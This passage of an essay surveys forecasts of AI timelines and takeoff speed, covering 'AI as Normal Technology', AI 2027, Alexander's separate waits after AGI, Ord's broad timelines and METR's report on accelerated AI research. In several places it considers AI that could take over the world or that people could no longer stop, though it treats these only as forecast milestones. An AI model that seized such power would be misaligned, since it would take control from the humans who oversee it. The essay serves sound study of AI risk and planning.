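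They still disagreed about how early in a takeoff that point comes, and perhaps about dates as well. Kokotajlo gave a 25% chance that tiny self-replicating machines would be taking large parts of the Earth apart by 2030.

The usual evidence couldn't settle this, because both men expected ordinary economic growth in the years before the point of no return. Kokotajlo said he was still looking for predictions that people could test before then. Sarma and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the current debate about diffusion, the spread of AI through firms and the economy. People who expect rapid diffusion argue that we can't learn anything from today's productivity figures about AI that could solve its own deployment problems.

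### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. They published it as *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods such as language models, innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption begins when people decide to use the products.

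Narayanan later separated early adoption from the deeper changes that follow it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he used software engineering to illustrate these stages.

| Stage | In software engineering | How far along |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | language models that write code | improving rapidly |
| Products | coding agents | in wide use |
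| Early adoption | programmers learn which ways of using agents produce reliable software | under way |
| Adaptation | companies reorganise, perhaps by writing their own software instead of buying it | barely begun, and likely to take decades |

His main evidence for the last row is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came from changes that took forty years. Owners put power wherever they needed it, arranged the building around an assembly line, and changed how they trained and hired workers.

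Narayanan gives two reasons why better models alone won't shorten the wait. One is reliability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks may succeed at the same 70% every time, so a company can safely hand those tasks over. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Both agents get the same benchmark score. When his team measured models released over about two years, they found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

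The other reason is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it afterwards. If AI wrote and debugged the code instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish their projects only 1.5 times as fast.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that their framework predicts "slow timelines" because AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, because a weak new model doesn't support their view any more than a breakthrough tomorrow would count against it.

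The word "normal" has also caused misunderstandings. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan describes AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. By Karnofsky's 2016 definition, they are forecasting transformative AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting something very much like AGI over the next few decades, but expresses concern that this is a misreading. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they doubted that it would get their point across.

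Narayanan agrees with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, once people have dealt with regulation, reliability and unwritten professional knowledge. That may take a couple of decades. But he thinks AI with humanlike creativity is a very long way off. He could therefore truthfully give his AGI timeline as "zero" or "decades", depending on the definition.

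### Who has to adopt it

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that organisations making consequential decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, mostly still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a sepsis-detection tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Alexander, a doctor, accepts that there is still no good AI for sepsis. But he cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals' approval.

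On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The two statistics are compatible because one measures how many people have started using AI and the other measures how much they use it. Each side thinks its own measure better predicts what comes next. Alexander adds that hours may be a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

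In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model at once, and if that model speeds up research, the scenario doesn't depend on how quickly hospitals adopt it. Cotra made a similar point to Narayanan in 2025. By their shared account, he was asking when AI will have spread everywhere, which depends on the most conservative users, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences will appear. People with harmful aims, in particular, won't wait for regulators. Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement and predicted that the rest of the world will feel the effects gradually, whatever happens inside AI companies.

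The factory example is good evidence about his question but much weaker evidence about hers, because an AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to retrain a workforce or rearrange a building.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI itself can learn. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop because each improvement needed more driving in real conditions, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand that driving. Alexander answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how little machines learn from each hour on the road, and that could improve.

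This is a good answer about driving, but it doesn't help with medicine. Narayanan says trials of a new treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and more intelligence doesn't make patients' bodies respond sooner. Alexander thinks superintelligent AI could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape, which might save some of that time. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't treat the delay as fixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation, and present such reforms as a reason for founding a new research organisation.

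Alexander thinks the main disagreement is about self-improving AI. In 2025 his group expected self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed self-improvement, because they thought AI couldn't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

Kapoor and colleagues now give the possibility more attention, writing in November 2026 that they take it seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They believe AI's performance on open-ended work is falling further behind its performance on work that is easy to check. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covered well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right.

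*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises another objection, that Narayanan and Kapoor infer AI's continuity with past technologies from the gradual arrival of its impacts. The paper argues that these impacts may be gradual only at first. On Cotra's fast view, too, outsiders see little change in physical technology until shortly before everything changes. Little economic change from AI in 2027 would therefore fit both sides' expectations.

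### What the two sides agreed, and for how long

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then organised a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. Kapoor and Narayanan signed it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*.

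They first defined a milestone, "strong AGI", as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until then, taking over some tasks while people move to others and spreading through the economy fairly gradually. They also agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all.

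That agreement complicates Cotra's diagnosis. She suspects that people who aren't worried would see little significance in AI that could do all of a scientist's thinking. But Narayanan and Kapoor, the most prominent people on that side, would say their view had failed if strong AGI arrived in 2028. They don't expect it to, because they think no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it has to learn from long use in the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. So they have very late dates for strong AGI but an early date for the weaker thing that Narayanan is willing to call AGI. Cowen fits Cotra's description much better.

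The signatories also agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, including all three versions of ARC-AGI, but still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At the start of that year, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently.

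They left the larger questions open. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are weak evidence of whether AI can replace people at work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The others expect AI to become reliable in everyday use within ten years, plausibly five. The two sides also disagree on whether automating AI research would make AI's abilities grow explosively or run into a shortage of real-world data.

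The two groups agreed on a good deal of policy, which a reader who knew them only as "fast" and "slow" might not have guessed. All five thought that making AI reliably act on human values was an unsolved problem, and wanted to keep current AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also wanted AI companies to be more open, and thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous whether or not one was likely.

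Some of the points the two sides agreed on have not held up well. The *AI 2027* signatories agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably come after 2028, since their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would reach a similar milestone, dominating experts in every field, before 2028. At least some of them can no longer hold the agreed view. The prediction about discovering new science also looks too cautious for mathematics, where AI has since solved famous open problems.

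The group planned to look for measurements that would show early which future is coming. Narayanan had already named several to Cotra. He would count it as strong evidence against his view if training on games carried over to open-ended work, or if a small team built an agent reliable enough for shopping, even one too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. METR's main finding at Anthropic was about research speed, not how much authority the company gives its AI.

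### A separate number for each wait

Scott Alexander avoids much of this confusion by forecasting AGI and later developments separately. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a median date of 2034. He then estimates how long after AGI each of several later developments will take.

| From AGI until | 25% chance it takes less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
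|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year, given its own labs and factories | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

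He gives no third figure for jobs because he expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

He calls the wait for AI to do half of knowledge work the diffusion gap. Personal computers took about twenty years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, so he halves that to about ten years. The gap could be shorter still because a company that buys computers needs an IT department, whereas AGI could install itself and train the staff. Regulation is his main reason for expecting longer delays, though he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

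His median estimate of the wait for superhuman AI is four years, because chess and Go machines took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. That is shorter than the ten years he allows for human-level AI to spread through offices, so he expects AI to surpass human geniuses before that spread is complete. A forecaster can therefore accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion and still expect superintelligence soon.

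The third row of the table is very close to Cotra's yardstick, since it describes a hundred years of progress in one calendar year. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI becomes capable of this within two years of AGI, which is roughly a fast takeoff, and another 25% chance that it takes more than fifty years, which for most purposes is no takeoff. No single one of Cotra's three camps can summarize this forecast. He doubts such rapid progress mainly because inventors usually need many people to be using one level of technology before they can reach the next. If each level takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can produce a hundred levels in a year.

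Medians don't generally add, so adding the ten-year diffusion gap to 2034 doesn't necessarily give his median for AI doing half of knowledge work. If the two waits are independent and each has a long tail of late outcomes, that median would usually be later than 2044. His most likely scenario is faster than either date suggests, with AGI arriving in 2031 and AI doing more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. AI that could produce a century of progress in a year appears at about the same time, and the point of no return follows in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

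### When a "slow" takeoff comes sooner

The words for takeoff speed have caused much the same trouble as the words for timelines. The LessWrong writer Raemon long assumed that a "slow takeoff" was one that took more calendar time. But Paul Christiano, who popularised the term, used it for a takeoff that is smooth and continuous. Christiano also happened to expect later dates, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (Raemon, 2024), Raemon complains that people have wasted a lot of time arguing past one another, and that policymakers will predictably think "slow" means they have longer.

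They may have less time. In a smooth takeoff, each improvement in AI helps produce the next from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end.

Suppose superintelligence requires ten more years of research at the human pace. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.5 in the first year, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and 4 in the fourth, researchers finish shortly before the end of the fourth year. Now suppose AI doesn't speed up research until eight of the ten years' work is done, and then multiplies the pace by twenty. The last two years' work takes about five weeks, but superintelligence arrives after more than eight years. The first case is the one people call a slow takeoff, yet it produces superintelligence in less than half the time.

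These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if both cases involve the same amount of work. Raemon only weakly expects smooth takeoffs to come sooner on average. Cotra says almost the opposite, that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect it to start later. They may not disagree, because Cotra uses "slow" for a takeoff delayed by the need for robots and factories, while Raemon uses it for one without jumps.

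Other people use "slow takeoff" differently. Narayanan told Cotra that "slow takeoff is core to my thinking", but he was predicting changes over decades, while in Cotra's slow takeoff the world becomes unrecognisable within years. The AI Futures Project expects one of the fastest takeoffs, but says its forecasts contain no discontinuities, so its takeoff would count as slow by Christiano's usage. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

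Raemon suggests "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", which are less likely to be misheard as "short". He would accept "continuous" and "discontinuous" but thinks they have too many syllables to catch on. One reader said he had always taken "fast" to mean a steep curve, so the title's "even faster takeoff" confused him. He proposed describing a forecast by whether the change comes soon or late and whether it is rapid or gradual. That would separate the date from the pace, though "gradual" could still mean five years to Cotra and forty to Narayanan.

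## Toby Ord's proposal to hold "broad" timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of holding short or long timelines. He thinks nobody has enough evidence to settle the question, and he argues that a wide spread is the reasonable response when experts go on disagreeing. He complains that people treat the question as a contest, joining a side and gloating when the latest evidence favours it.

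Ord points out that when two equally good judges disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time. Anyone who is confident of a narrow range must instead think that equally well-informed people who disagree have almost no chance of being right. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can weigh all their evidence. Many people whom others place in one camp already have wide distributions. Kokotajlo, a leading figure on the "short" side, had an 80% interval that extended past 2050. In 2023, Epoch summarised the leading forecasts of transformative AI, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

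Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead, or from about 2029 to 2126. He wants to know how long people have to influence how AI turns out.

A reader objected that people will argue for years about whether AI has become able to take over, just as they argue about AGI. Ord accepted that his milestone is vague but knew of no precise one that would serve his purpose. If he forecast when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline. He would also have to guess how hard the last 1% of jobs are, though some of them may stay with humans only for legal reasons. This is a fair defence, but because the milestone is vague, two people could both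 forecast 2038 and mean different events.

### Two claims that can both be true

Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Enthusiasts and people worried about AI point to the possibility that it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously even if it is unlikely. More cautious people reply that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Ord says both statements are true of his own distribution.

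He gives four points on it. The other two figures in this table are approximate because they come from a smooth curve drawn through those four.

| Years from March 2026 | Date | Chance that transformative AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2029 | 10% |
| 5 | 2031 | about 20% |
| 10 | 2036 | about 43% (from the curve) |
| 12 | 2038 | 50% |
| 20 | 2046 | about 61% (from the curve) |
| 100 | 2126 | 90% |

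The chance of arrival within three years is 10%, which is high enough to worry about. The chance that it takes between ten and twenty years is 61% minus 43%, or about 18%, so the cautious reply is also true. But if "a few years" means five, the early chance is 20% and the two are about equal. The cautious speaker could more safely say that AI will probably take more than ten years, which has a chance of about 57%.

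If both speakers have this distribution, their dispute is verbal by Chalmers's test. But speakers often have different distributions. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question about the probability of AGI by 2027 with 50% and 6%, respectively, and a difference in emphasis can't explain that gap.

Kokotajlo and Ngo had agreed in 2021 to replace the labels with numbers. Ord thinks a single number is not enough, because if a forecaster says "four years", nearly everyone will hear "three to five" and start complaining once the named year has passed. When a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Another reader suggested giving the dates by which the probability of arrival reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, because Americans already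 read university applicants' test scores in this form. Ord's dates would be roughly 2032, 2038 and some time in the 2060s.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord thinks a minister who hears that the experts disagree would make a serious mistake by either believing whichever date is most convenient or waiting until they agree. He compares the minister to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting within a year. The mayor can't assume that it won't erupt just because some experts think it won't. In a later interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he adds that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. Waiting for certainty about AI is also a mistake, because certainty will probably come only with the events themselves, too late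 for anything but crude responses.

Because the world is least prepared for an early arrival, Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to give early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks people who already work on AI's risks do this, and that some may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one.

If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will have changed by then. Other companies may be in the lead, and China may have built its own chip industry after thirteen years of American export controls. High unemployment may have changed what regulation the public will accept. Ord therefore advises people not to fit their plans too closely to present conditions, and not to give up their principles to please whoever is in power now.

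He also advises them not to say things that would discredit them if AI came late, a concern he has about the *AI 2027* scenario. He gives AI a 10% chance of transforming the world by 2029, so someone who warns that this could happen has a 90% chance of appearing to be wrong. The warning may still have been right, but few people will think so unless they remember that the stated chance was only 10%.

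Ord mainly advises keeping some slow projects going. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI would come too soon. A new book would take about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving by then, which would reduce the book's expected value by 20%. He makes a similar case for founding research fields and organisations. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage charitable donations, has grown to more than 10,000 members in seventeen years.

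The 80% figure is too high for projects like that one, because it counts a project at full value if AI arrives any time after the fifth year, while a movement produces its benefits gradually. If those benefits came evenly between its fifth and twenty-fifth years, the movement would lose about half of them under Ord's curve, not a fifth. Building the movement could still be the best choice, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

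### Does early work do more good?

Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts for Redwood Research came up earlier, replied to the Forethought essay that he agreed with its thesis but thought most people should still focus on early dates. He argued that work changes the outcome more if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also expected work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early.

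The more likely AI is to arrive early, the less leverage the early work needs. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. With Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the early project is the better choice only if it does more than four times as much good as the late one when it succeeds. With Greenblatt's 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, it has to do only slightly more good. Automated research would probably come before Ord's milestone, which explains some of the gap between 20% and 50%. Even so, part of the apparent disagreement about strategy is about dates, which is easy to miss because both men's timelines can be called "broad".

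Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains that leverage also varies with the kind of work. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because early automation makes it easier for a few people to seize extreme power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

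They think researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage that. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups that use AI, probably have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away. The researchers call these rough estimates, but they are a reason to doubt that "most people" should concentrate on the same dates. Greenblatt partly anticipated this, since the counterargument he found most sympathetic also concerned improving the future.

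### Planning without a date

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on building more advanced AI, wants people to talk much less about timelines. She argues that a good plan should work over a wide range of dates, and that one that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. She has seen people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse. They treat the median forecast as a deadline, forgetting the good a project does before it is finished and the substantial chance that AI arrives later.

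Ord would agree with much of this. One reader who agreed with him about medians still thought better forecasts were worth having, partly because forecasts had persuaded people in governments to take AI seriously.

Dates also affect how best to campaign for a pause, though perhaps not whether a pause is justified. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wants AI companies to pause or slow down sharply. His median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows development, is perhaps early 2028, and he concludes that in many scenarios the slowdown would have to come within six to twelve months. He therefore recommends pressuring the companies directly or lobbying the California government. He would lobby the federal government mainly after a very serious incident. Someone who wanted the same pause but expected to have fifteen years might do better to support junior politicians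 who could later reach high office.

### How far to defer

Ord thinks it is reasonable to average the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023. An equally weighted average passes 50% in about 2036, close to Ord's own median. All three answered the same question, so the spread in their forecasts reflects real disagreement.

Equal weights make sense only if the forecasters are equally good judges. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give less weight to forecasters who expect slower progress. It is not a reason to ignore them, because Epoch's comparison of forecasts for 2025 suggests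 that short-term accuracy is weak evidence of who is right in the long run.

Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, because deference can make the same opinion count several times. When he does defer, his distribution gets slightly wider and its median slightly later.

These problems weaken the case for a forecast as wide as Ord's, though they don't justify a narrow one. Much of the weight that the 2023 average put on dates a century away came from Erdil, who has since moved his median from about 2063 to 2040. People who deferred to him then have the same reason to defer to his new view.

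### After METR's report

In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord still had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred. He couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. But he thought self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, and he saw several reasons why progress might take longer. Computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate, and AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. To learn to run a café in the same way, he said, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also made his planning advice more specific, saying that the community as a whole should prepare for every plausible date but each person can specialise in one.

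Four months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress had doubled in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

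The report doesn't settle most of the questions that keep late dates possible. In July, Wiblin had listed four: how wide a range of skills AI needs to improve itself unaided, whether current models lack some crucial ability, whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance on messy ones, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. METR's finding is most relevant to the last question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. Research has doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about shortages. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson added that a shortage could still slow research later and that an explosion was "far from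 inevitable".

Applying Ord's own rule to the November forecasts shows how much they should change his distribution. Kokotajlo gave a chance of more than 50% that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%, so their average is at least 35%. Even Erdil's figure is about twice the 10% that Ord gave an early date, though for a somewhat different event. The right-hand column of this table replaces Ord's 10% with 35% and shrinks the rest of his curve in proportion.

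| | Ord, March 2026 | With 35% by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2029 | 10% | 35% |
| Chance by 2031 | 20% | about 42% |
| Median | 2038 | about 2033 |
| Date with a 90% chance of arrival by then | 2126 | about 2100 |
| Expected value left to a five-year book | 80% | about 58% |

The median moves five years earlier, but the distribution still stretches over more than seventy years. Evidence that AI may arrive very soon does little to rule out a long wait if it doesn't arrive soon. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility, draws much the same practical conclusion as Ord. He writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when superintelligence hasn't arrived by then. The new numbers do change the balance between fast and slow work. In March, a book that takes five years to write had to be 1.25 times as valuable as a project that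 would finish before AI arrived, and now it has to be about 1.7 times.
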